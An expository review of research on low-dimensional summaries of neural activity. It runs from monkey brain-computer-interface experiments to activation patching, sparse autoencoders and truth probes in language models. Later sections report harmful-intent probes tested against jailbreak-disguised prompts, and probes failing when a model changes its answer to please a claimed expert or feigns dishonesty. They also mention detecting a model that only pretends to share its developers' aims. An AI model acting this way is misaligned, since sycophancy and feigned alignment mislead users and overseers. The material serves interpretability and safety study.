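Even inside the subspace, the monkeys didn't use every pattern that might have helped. Golub, Sadtler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning by neural reassociation*, analysed 48 experiments with inside-subspace mappings, in the original two monkeys and a third. They compared three ways in which activity might change:

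- In realignment, the monkey produces new patterns inside the subspace that control the cursor as well as possible.
- In rescaling, it increases activity along dimensions whose effect on the cursor has weakened and reduces activity along those whose effect has strengthened.
- In reassociation, it keeps the same collection of patterns but uses them for different movements.

Under reassociation, a pattern the monkey previously produced when aiming left might become its pattern for aiming up. To test this, Golub and colleagues measured how far each pattern after learning lay from the most similar patterns before learning. The overall collection had hardly changed, as reassociation predicts, but the patterns for each intended movement had changed considerably because the monkeys were reusing patterns from other movements.

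Reassociation also correctly predicted how well the monkeys would perform. In one session, a monkey reached every target under the original mapping, taking 0.88 seconds on average. Just after the switch, it succeeded on 18% of trials and took 3.73 seconds. After learning, it again reached every target but took 1.88 seconds. Realignment would have allowed faster control than the monkeys achieved.

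A subspace can therefore overstate what a circuit readily does, because it extends without limit while the population's activity occupied only a bounded cloud within it. The cloud might have expanded if the monkeys had tried harder, although Golub and colleagues found no larger changes when the new mapping gave the monkeys more reason to expand it. They also found signs that realignment contributed slightly in some sessions. Because they analysed only the ten factors, their results don't cover activity outside the subspace.

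With more practice, monkeys can produce neural activity patterns they didn't produce before. In 2019, Oby and colleagues gave monkeys a BCI mapping that required such patterns and coached them over several sessions while recording about 90 units. University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes* reports that after a week, a monkey could control the cursor by producing new patterns in its motor cortex. Steven Chase, one of the researchers, thinks practice builds new connections between neurons, but the recordings measured activity rather than connections.

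These experiments support the strong principle over hours, but they don't show that the subspace is permanent. A ten-dimensional summary could describe a real limit on the day of the recording and be out of date after a week of training.

The cause of the short-term limit is also uncertain. It could be the connections within the motor cortex, the signals that reach it, or the information the animal uses to correct its errors. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* explored the last possibility in a simulated network. The network could learn both inside and outside mappings with ideal error signals. When it had to learn how to turn cursor errors into useful feedback, it adapted much better to the inside mappings. An animal that fails to learn a pattern in a few hours may therefore be unable to work out how to produce it, even if its neural circuit is capable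 of producing it.

### Activity that won't run backwards

PCA and factor analysis ignore the order of the samples, so reversing a recording doesn't change the covariance matrix or the components. But a circuit may be able to pass through a series of patterns in only one direction.

Oby, Degenhart and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*, tested this by showing monkeys a two-dimensional view of their own motor-cortex activity. The activity directly set the position of a cursor, so the cursor traced the activity's path through a plane. When a monkey moved the cursor from target A to target B and back, the two paths could nearly overlap in one plane but curve apart in another. The researchers showed the monkeys the second plane and challenged them to move from A to B by following their usual B-to-A path in reverse.

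The monkeys could not do it, even with visual feedback and rewards. They also failed to follow other routes that departed from their natural sequences. Extended practice did not help, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025). But in *The one-way paths of neural population activity*, Pecchia quotes Byron Yu as saying the sequences are obligatory "on a one-to-two-hour timescale", so the results don't rule out the slower learning seen in 2019.

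The monkeys couldn't reverse the natural path of their neural activity, which is evidence that the motor cortex has dynamics of its own, meaning that its present activity constrains what it can do next. A static subspace omits this constraint, because it contains the same points whether the path runs forward or in reverse. To predict the failure, a low-dimensional description also needs rules for how activity changes.

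### When a fitted model has the wrong mechanism

Researchers often try to find such rules by training a recurrent network to reproduce neural recordings, then using the network's connections to explain the circuit. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, tested this procedure on simulated circuits whose mechanisms they knew. They recorded only some of each circuit's neurons and trained a second network to reproduce the recorded activity.

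The second network could match the recorded activity and still have the wrong mechanism. It could contain attractors that the original lacked. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that activity returns to after a disturbance. Neuroscientists often use attractors to explain memory, because they let a circuit hold a value after the input ends.

A simple case shows how missing neurons can create a false memory mechanism. Suppose ten unrecorded neurons fire one after another, and each excites the same recorded neuron for one time-step. The recorded neuron stays at an activity of 1 for ten steps, although it has no memory. A model with only this neuron can reproduce those ten steps with the rule

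h(t + 1) = h(t)

In the model, the neuron sustains its own activity, so if a brief stimulation raised that activity from 1 to 1.5, it would stay at 1.5 indefinitely. In the original circuit, it would return to 1 on the next step, when the next unrecorded neuron set its activity. Stimulation can therefore distinguish the two mechanisms, even though they produce the same recording during those ten steps.

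Qian and colleagues found such mismatches in circuits with low-dimensional activity, including circuits that pass activity forward through a chain and circuits with low-rank connectivity, where a few patterns determine the connections between many neurons. Low-dimensional activity doesn't make the mechanism easier to identify, because many different circuits can produce it.

A summary that includes connections as well as activity can predict the effect of changing the circuit. Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023) argue in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition* that researchers need to connect manifolds with circuits to test theories of neural computation causally. Langdon and Engel (2025) make this connection in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*.

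They trained recurrent networks on a task in which a context cue determines whether to respond to the colour or the motion of a stimulus. They then fitted a much smaller network, a latent circuit, whose few nodes stand for the contexts, the sensory signals and the choices. If x is the activity of these nodes and y is the activity of the large network, the fit requires

y ≈ Qx

The columns of Q are directions in the large network, one for each node. Unlike PCA coordinates, the nodes influence one another through connections and must also produce the correct choices. In the latent circuits, the context nodes inhibited the sensory signal that was irrelevant in the current context.

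Each connection in the latent circuit corresponds to a pattern of connections in the large network. If q_i and q_j are the columns of Q for nodes i and j, strengthening the connection from j to i by an amount δ corresponds to adding

δ q_i q_jᵀ

to the large network's connection matrix. Langdon and Engel could therefore use the latent circuit to predict how the large network's decisions would change if they altered its connections, then make the alterations and check. For example, weakening the suppression should let the irrelevant signal influence the choice. The changes in behaviour matched the predictions.

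This is direct evidence that a low-dimensional summary can capture a mechanism. But Langdon and Engel changed connections only in artificial networks, where they had access to every unit. They found similar suppression of irrelevant signals in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing the same task, but didn't alter the monkeys' circuits. A latent circuit fitted to recordings from part of a brain could still have the problem Qian and colleagues identified.

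### Patching one direction of activity

In artificial networks, researchers can replace activity directly. In activation patching, they run a model on two inputs, copy some of its internal activity from one run into the other and see how the output changes. In subspace activation patching, they copy only the part of the activity that lies along a few chosen directions. If h is the original activity, h′ is the activity on the other input and P is the projection onto those directions, the patched activity is

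h + P(h′ − h)

Suppose a language model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". If patching in the activity along one direction from a version where Mary is the giver changes the answer from "Mary" to "John", that direction seems to represent who receives the drink. Distributed alignment search can find such directions by adjusting a set of directions until patching them has the intended effect.

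Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction can pass this test without being the one the model normally uses. Their smallest example has one input, x, and three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

During ordinary operation, the model's output always equals x, and only the third unit is responsible for it. The first unit also carries x, but its output weight is zero, so it is causally disconnected. The second unit could affect the output, but it is dormant because its value is always zero.

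Now combine them in the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. Patching v from an input of x′ into an input of x adds (x′ − x)/2 to each of the first two units. The output becomes

y = 2(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′

The patch has exactly the effect an analyst would expect if v represented the input. The disconnected unit supplies the information about which input the model received, and the dormant unit passes it to the output. The table shows what happens when the original input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5:

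| Direction patched | Hidden activity after patching | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit, disconnected | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit, dormant | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit, the normal pathway | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units combined | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| First and third units combined | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The direction v needn't weight the two units equally. If v makes an angle α with the first unit, the patch changes the second unit by sin α cos α times x′ − x. If the second unit's output weight is 10 instead of 2, an angle of about 6° produces the full effect, even though v then points almost entirely along the disconnected unit.

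Transformers have many disconnected directions. Each feedforward network in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions of hidden activity have no effect on the network's output. Many may still vary with the input. A search that optimizes only for the right output can combine one of these directions with a normally inactive one that affects later layers.

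Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a feedforward layer while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. They tested it by removing the part that couldn't affect the layer's output. This should have done little harm if the rest of the direction carried the information, but it removed much of the patch's effect. A direction in the model's main stream of activity, at a place suggested by earlier work on the circuit, still worked after the same test.

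They also found the illusion in factual recall and connected it to a method for editing facts through a simple change to a layer's weights. A patch that works through a dormant pathway can correspond to a successful edit in a layer that doesn't normally store the fact. This may explain why earlier researchers found that the best layers to edit were not always the ones where the fact appeared to be stored.

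### The reply and what stands after it

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that the definition of an illusion is so broad that reasonable and intuitive explanations can meet it. The test could then reject directions that Makelov and colleagues would themselves accept. Wu and colleagues also attributed the illusions found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

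The three-unit network supports part of this objection. The direction that combines the first and third units has a disconnected component, but patching it gives (5, 0, 5), the same activity the model produces for an input of 5. A disconnected component is therefore not a fault in itself. When a network represents one feature across many units, we would expect some of that activity to have no effect on the next layer.

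Removing the disconnected part distinguishes the two combined directions in this small example. It reduces the first-and-second combination to the dormant unit, which has no effect when patched, and the first-and-third combination to the normal pathway, which keeps its full effect. Wu and colleagues object that analysts can't rely on the definition to make this distinction in general.

The reply by Wu and colleagues doesn't overturn the algebra. A patch can produce the right output through a pathway that the model wasn't using, so changing the model's behaviour isn't enough to identify its normal mechanism. The two groups disagree about how often this happens in practice and how to detect it. Makelov and colleagues recommended combining subspace patching with other evidence, such as knowledge of the surrounding circuit, rather than abandoning it. Wu and colleagues credited their examples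 with advancing the field.

More flexible searches make the problem worse. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues searched with nonlinear transformations of the activity instead of linear directions. They proved that, under fairly general assumptions, a sufficiently flexible transformation can match any network to any algorithm. Even in randomly initialised language models that couldn't do the task with the names, the patches they found produced the intended answer every time, because the transformation supplied the structure that the models lacked. An analyst who replaces PCA with a nonlinear method to follow a curved manifold therefore needs to limit that method's flexibility before counting a successful patch as evidence.

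### Activity the model never produces by itself

In the three-unit network, the deceptive patch produces (3, 2, 1), which is out of distribution because the second entry is always zero in natural activity. Rejecting any intervention that produces unnatural activity might avoid the illusion, but it would also reject the correct patch to the third unit. That patch produces (1, 0, 5), whereas the first and third entries are always equal in natural activity.

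*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* divides departures from natural activity into harmless ones, which don't affect behaviour, and pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways. The mismatch in (1, 0, 5) is harmless because the first unit doesn't affect the output. The nonzero second entry in (3, 2, 1) is pernicious because it activates a pathway that is normally silent. The paper found that several common intervention methods move activity away from its natural distribution, so the problem isn't limited to badly designed patches.

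In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that two ways of disrupting a prompt could point to different parts of a model as the source of a fact. One method adds random noise to the vectors that represent certain words, and the other replaces those words with similar ones. Zhang and Nanda recommended replacing words where possible, because noise can put the model into states that ordinary text doesn't produce.

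The paper on divergent representations also tested a way to keep patched activity closer to normal. For each patch, the analyst finds natural activity from other inputs that already have the desired properties. For example, if a patch should change only the recipient, from Mary to John, the analyst collects activity from sentences in which John is the recipient and the other relevant details match. The search for directions then includes a penalty for patched activity that lies far from these examples. The penalty reduced departures from natural activity while preserving the intended effect on behaviour.

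The penalty reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of activating a hidden pathway. A small departure can matter if later layers are very sensitive to it, just as a low-variance direction with a large readout weight can dominate an output. The analyst also has to know which details should stay the same. As with the two-feature networks, an intervention can miss a cause that the analyst never thought to test.

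The examples of natural activity also come from a particular set of inputs. Activity that never occurs when a model processes short English sentences might be common when it processes computer code, and a pathway that is inactive on one kind of text might be essential on another.

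## Pretrained language models: sparse dictionaries and probes on new kinds of text

Researchers usually fit a summary of a pretrained language model to one collection of text and then use it to explain the model's behaviour on others. These collections can differ greatly, because the same model may process news, computer code and financial reports. Two common summaries are sparse dictionaries, which describe the model's activity with a few features at a time, and linear probes, which are trained to detect one property.

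### Many features, used a few at a time

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activity vector h into a much longer list z, in which almost every entry is zero. Each entry gives the strength of one feature, such as a mention of a living room. The decoder stores a direction for each feature and adds up the directions of the active ones, each multiplied by its strength:

ĥ = Wz + b

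The columns of W are the dictionary, and b is a constant. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h while keeping few features active. A transcoder has the same form as an autoencoder, but instead of summarising the activity at one point, it reconstructs the output of a layer's feedforward network from that network's input. It therefore summarises a step in the computation.

A sparse dictionary simplifies a model's activity by describing each activity vector with only a few features, not by reducing the number of dimensions. GPT-2 Small's activity vectors have 768 entries, and a dictionary for them may have 24,576 features. Researchers still fit the dictionary to particular text, so it can fail on other text for the same reason that principal components can fail on new data.

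Suppose activity has two dimensions, and the training text produces only vectors along the axes, such as (3, 0) or (0, −2). A dictionary with four features, one for each direction along each axis, can reconstruct these vectors with one feature at a time. If new text produces (2, 2), the best single-feature reconstruction is (2, 0) or (0, 2), which loses half the squared length. The dictionary covers both dimensions but has no diagonal feature, because reconstructing the training vectors didn't require one.

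A linear probe is a simpler summary that requires labelled examples. For example, to detect harmful prompts, an analyst collects activity from harmful and harmless prompts and fits weights θ and a constant c so that θᵀh + c is high for the harmful ones. This reduces the activity vector h to one number. The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks examples backwards scores near 0.

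### Dictionaries under three shifts

Lim and colleagues trained autoencoders and transcoders for GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B on text like the models' own training data. They then tested them on web text from after each model's training cutoff, on financial filings, and on HaluEval, a set of prompts that induce hallucinations. They used three measures:

- **Comprehensiveness** tests how much of a prediction depends on the top 32 features. If L is the score that the model gives to the target token, it is (L with all features − L without the top 32) / |L with all features − L with none|.
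- **Normalised AOPC** averages the same ratio over removals of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 features.
- **Loss change** is the size of the change in the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activity. Zero is best.

If the token's score is 10 with all features, 4 with none and 5 without the top 32, comprehensiveness is 5/6, or 0.83. It can exceed 1 if the remaining features push the score below 4. Only the loss change uses the original activity. The first two measures compare the reconstruction only with weakened versions of itself, so a dictionary could do well on both and still differ from the original model.

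We need a dictionary's scores on familiar text to tell whether a shift made it less faithful. The table gives these scores for the unadapted transcoders, along with the distance between each transcoder's leading 64 directions and the activity's top 64-dimensional subspace. The largest possible distance is 11.3.

| Unadapted transcoder | Familiar text | Later web text | Financial filings | HaluEval |
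|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, comprehensiveness | 1.011 | 1.017 | 1.025 | 0.737 |
| GPT-2 Small, subspace distance | 5.89 | 6.17 | 9.79 | 9.97 |
| Pythia-1.4B, comprehensiveness | 0.746 | 1.091 | 0.828 | 1.021 |
| Pythia-1.4B, subspace distance | 7.73 | 8.72 | 10.75 | 10.46 |

Only GPT-2 Small on HaluEval shows a clear drop in comprehensiveness. Pythia's transcoder scored higher under every shift than on familiar text. Pythia's autoencoder didn't reconstruct shifted text noticeably worse than familiar text. Its loss change was 0.025 on familiar text and 0.017 to 0.025 under the shifts. These comparisons are rough, because some kinds of text may depend on fewer features than others.

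The subspace distance increased under every shift, as Lim and colleagues expected from the theory, but it predicted comprehensiveness poorly. For GPT-2 Small, the distances for financial filings and HaluEval were almost the same, but comprehensiveness was normal for the filings and much lower for HaluEval. This doesn't contradict their propositions, which limit reconstruction loss rather than errors in behaviour.

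### Correcting a dictionary with data from the new setting

Lim and colleagues use the same correction as on the small network. It changes only the decoder, so each input still activates the same features with the same strengths. The first step finds the top r directions of the new activity and rotates the dictionary's leading r directions onto them, using the rotation that changes the dictionary least. The second step refits the features' directions by regression to reconstruct the new activity better, with penalties that keep them close to the rotated dictionary and to the subspace spanned by the new activity's top r directions.

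The researchers also tested each step separately, using GPT-2 Small's transcoder on HaluEval with r = 32:

| Version | Subspace distance | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refitting only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotation and refitting | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Rotation alone aligned the subspaces perfectly but made comprehensiveness much worse. It kept only 32 of the 768 dimensions, and the encoder's feature strengths no longer suited the rotated directions. An analyst who measured faithfulness by subspace distance would have chosen the worst of the four versions.

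Rotation isn't always harmful. Lim and colleagues' tuning procedure selected rotation alone in four of the six autoencoder cases. On HaluEval, rotation raised the comprehensiveness of GPT-2 Small's autoencoder from 1.13 to 1.30 and reduced the loss change from 0.041 to 0.002. That rotation kept 512 dimensions, so it discarded much less.

The next table compares the full correction with other methods for the transcoders on HaluEval. The retrained transcoders learned from 100 million tokens of shifted text, while the correction used about 2,000 prompts to find the subspace and 2,048 activity vectors to refit the dictionary.

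| Method | GPT-2 Small, comprehensiveness | GPT-2 Small, loss change | Pythia-1.4B, comprehensiveness | Pythia-1.4B, loss change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary | 0.737 | 0.047 | 1.021 | 0.035 |
| Retrained on shifted text | 0.528 | 0.276 | 1.393 | 0.031 |
| Principal components refitted to shifted text | 0.910 | 0.081 | 1.364 | 0.058 |
| Two-step correction | 0.963 | 0.001 | 1.693 | 0.028 |

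Refitted principal components beat the original dictionaries on comprehensiveness but changed the models' predictions more. Lim and colleagues call this comparison approximate, because representing an activity vector generally takes all the components but only a few dictionary features. Across all the shifts and both types of dictionary, the correction beat every trained alternative on all 18 GPT-2 Small scores and was best or tied for best on 15 of the 18 Pythia scores.

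Some of this advantage may come from tuning. Lim and colleagues chose the correction's settings separately for each shift, partly by comprehensiveness and loss change, though they used different prompts for the final test. They give no error bars for the main results. The correction also raised comprehensiveness on familiar text, from 1.01 to 1.11 for GPT-2 Small's transcoder and from 0.75 to 0.82 for Pythia's. It therefore fits the dictionary more closely to whatever text the analyst is studying, as well as repairing damage from a shift.

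The largest model they tested was Llama-3.1-8B, with a public autoencoder of 131,072 features and HaluEval as the only dataset. The correction raised comprehensiveness from 0.789 to 0.794 and reduced the loss change from 0.065 to 0.060. Without scores on familiar text, we can't tell whether the shift had harmed this autoencoder.

Changing a feature's direction could also make its label wrong. In one example, where the correct next word was "American", the original directions of three features favoured unrelated nouns over nationalities by a score of 0.55, while the corrected directions favoured nationalities by 1.39. But Lim and colleagues had selected these features for their effect in the corrected dictionary. When they instead selected nationality features using the original dictionary and tested them on new prompts, the average preference for nationalities rose only from 1.31 to 1.39.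 About 94% of the individual effects kept the same sign, so most of the old labels probably still applied.

The correction needs no labels, but like any refitting it needs activity from the new setting, so it can't help with text that nobody has collected.

### Dictionary features against ordinary probes

If a dictionary finds the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from a few of its features might be more reliable on new text than an ordinary probe. An ordinary probe can use any pattern in the model's activity, including accidental differences between the training examples. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B.

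Their training data combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions. They disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They also turned some harmful text into innocuous requests, for example by asking the model only to count the words in the text. The shifted test set contained 3,850 examples from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and two new innocuous tasks, such as listing synonyms.

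The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on the shifted set. Classifiers based on one dictionary feature couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 features, they did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on the shifted ones. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the ordinary probe.

Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the dictionary's reconstructions, which shows more directly what the dictionary discarded. On familiar test prompts, these probes scored only 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activity, but on shifted prompts they scored 0.048 lower. An analyst who checked only familiar prompts would have concluded that the dictionary kept almost everything relevant to harmful intent. After the dictionary was trained further on chat data, the gap on shifted prompts was still 0.039,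 so a lack of chat data doesn't explain most of the gap.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two approaches on 113 classification datasets, mainly using Gemma-2-9B. For eight datasets, they also built shifted test sets by translating the text, altering names, replacing historical figures with cartoon characters, or using harder versions of the task. Dictionary-based probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression under these shifts. Even without a shift, they beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of the datasets.

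One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single dictionary feature that seemed to represent mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on this task in English but only 0.64 in French. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. "Mentions of living rooms" therefore described the feature well on English text but was too broad overall.

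They also asked another language model to identify features that seemed irrelevant to the task. Keeping only the most relevant of eight features raised the scores under distribution shift by 0.02 and 0.05 on two tasks, much less than the shift had lowered them. The main problem therefore seems to be that relevant features, like the one for living rooms, don't generalise.

Dictionaries were more useful for finding faults in datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed from one feature that only their harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect question marks. They removed such clues before the comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues used dictionary features to find similar faults, but showed that ordinary probes could reveal them too.

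Dictionaries may still be useful as explanations despite these results. Smith and colleagues point out that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary might perform worse than an ordinary probe. The probe's direction can predict harmful intent, but it doesn't explain how the model recognises it. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the 113-dataset study, adds that future autoencoders might be useful even if current ones aren't.

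### Do directions for truth carry over?

The harmful-intent probe shows that a one-dimensional summary can still work under a large distribution shift. Researchers have also tested whether a direction that separates true from false statements in one setting does so in another.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on simple statements about cities, then tested them on negated versions. By layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on the simple statements. But on the negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones.

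A probe could produce this reversal by detecting whether the city and country belong together:

| Statement | City and country match? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | No | Yes |

In the first two rows, a match is the same as truth, so training on simple statements can't distinguish the two. Similarly, shallow sentences couldn't distinguish bracket models that tracked the exact depth from those that tracked only whether it was odd or even. In the middle layers of Llama, the probes generalised well to negated statements, which suggests that the model had by then computed something closer to truth. Even there, the directions were reliable mostly for recalling facts, and they failed when the model had to count or do multi-step arithmetic.

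*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also tested transfer to negated statements, in models with up to 70 billion parameters. It proposed that successful transfer depends more on the language model than on the type of probe, but it counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low standard. Poulis and colleagues summarise its results as showing that probes transfer well across simple logical changes and less well to question answering.

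Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers to questions were correct, using seven datasets and models of up to 8 billion parameters. The probes transferred well among three sets of factual questions, but not to or from biology and mathematics. A probe trained on six of the datasets didn't work well on the seventh.

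In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged the difference in activity between right and wrong answers to 50 science questions. The resulting direction also helped choose answers in related school subjects, but not on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

Both papers connect poor transfer to the angles between probes, but angles alone can be misleading. Suppose one probe computes h₁ + h₂ and another computes h₁ − h₂, so their directions are at right angles. If h₁ and h₂ are uncorrelated, with variances of 19 and 1, the probes' scores still have a correlation of (19 − 1)/(19 + 1) = 0.9, because both depend mostly on h₁. If a shift reduces the variance of h₁ to 1, the correlation falls to zero.

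Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used a measure of similarity that takes these variances into account. For probes θ_A and θ_B and test data with covariance matrix Σ, it is

θ_AᵀΣθ_B / √(θ_AᵀΣθ_A × θ_BᵀΣθ_B)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. The close fit is expected, since probes with similar scores should separate the examples about equally well. The measure requires data from the new setting and a probe trained on them, so researchers can't use it to predict failures in advance.

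Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B with any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. This is strong evidence that the probes can generalize, because the subjects differ so much. But the probes barely beat guessing (AUROC of about 0.55) when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert.

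The probes did little better when the researchers told the model to pretend to be dishonest and counted true statements as lies because they went against what the user expected. This result is harder to interpret, since a probe that detects truth itself should fail such a test. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the types of data together, it worked well on each of them. A general direction therefore exists for these datasets, even though no single dataset was enough to find it. But the combined probe had seen examples of every type, so its success doesn't show that it would work on a new kind of lie.

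The model may not use the general direction when it answers questions. Pushing activity along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing along the general direction made it slightly less confident. Further training of the model can also make a probe less effective. For probes trained on ordinary statements, the AUROC for detecting answers changed to please a user fell from 0.74 before Llama-70B's chat training to 0.62 afterwards.

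These probe studies tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the dictionary studies only up to 9 billion. The results may not carry over to newer and more capable models.

### How much a short explanation can leave out

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that the problem is not specific to any one method. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte and more than a billion times smaller. If so short a description captured everything the model did, they argue, the model probably would not have needed to be so large.

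They expect a short explanation to capture general patterns but miss unusual cases, which often carry the risks. One of their examples is a months-long study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which researchers identified components involved in one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those components explained less of the model's behaviour.

The argument is convincing against a short explanation of everything a large model does, but weaker against an explanation of one ability. A model's file size is only a rough guide to how much there is to explain. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, so some of the weights must be redundant. A short rule can also cover endless cases if it captures the right computation, as a rule for matching brackets does.

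Two months before that article appeared, Smith and colleagues had argued that an explanation doesn't have to be complete to be useful. An approximate account might be enough to investigate a strange failure or detect that a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. Hendrycks and Hiscott also accept partial descriptions. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons and using them, for example, to make models more honest. But researchers also have to find those patterns in particular data, and, as with the truth probes, a pattern can work across several subjects and then fail on a new kind of lie.

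How much an explanation can leave out depends on its purpose. A probe that detects nearly all harmful prompts can be useful even if nobody understands the few it misses, as long as developers have other safeguards and keep testing it on new jailbreaks. But to show that a model will never help with a dangerous request, they need an explanation that covers those few prompts too.
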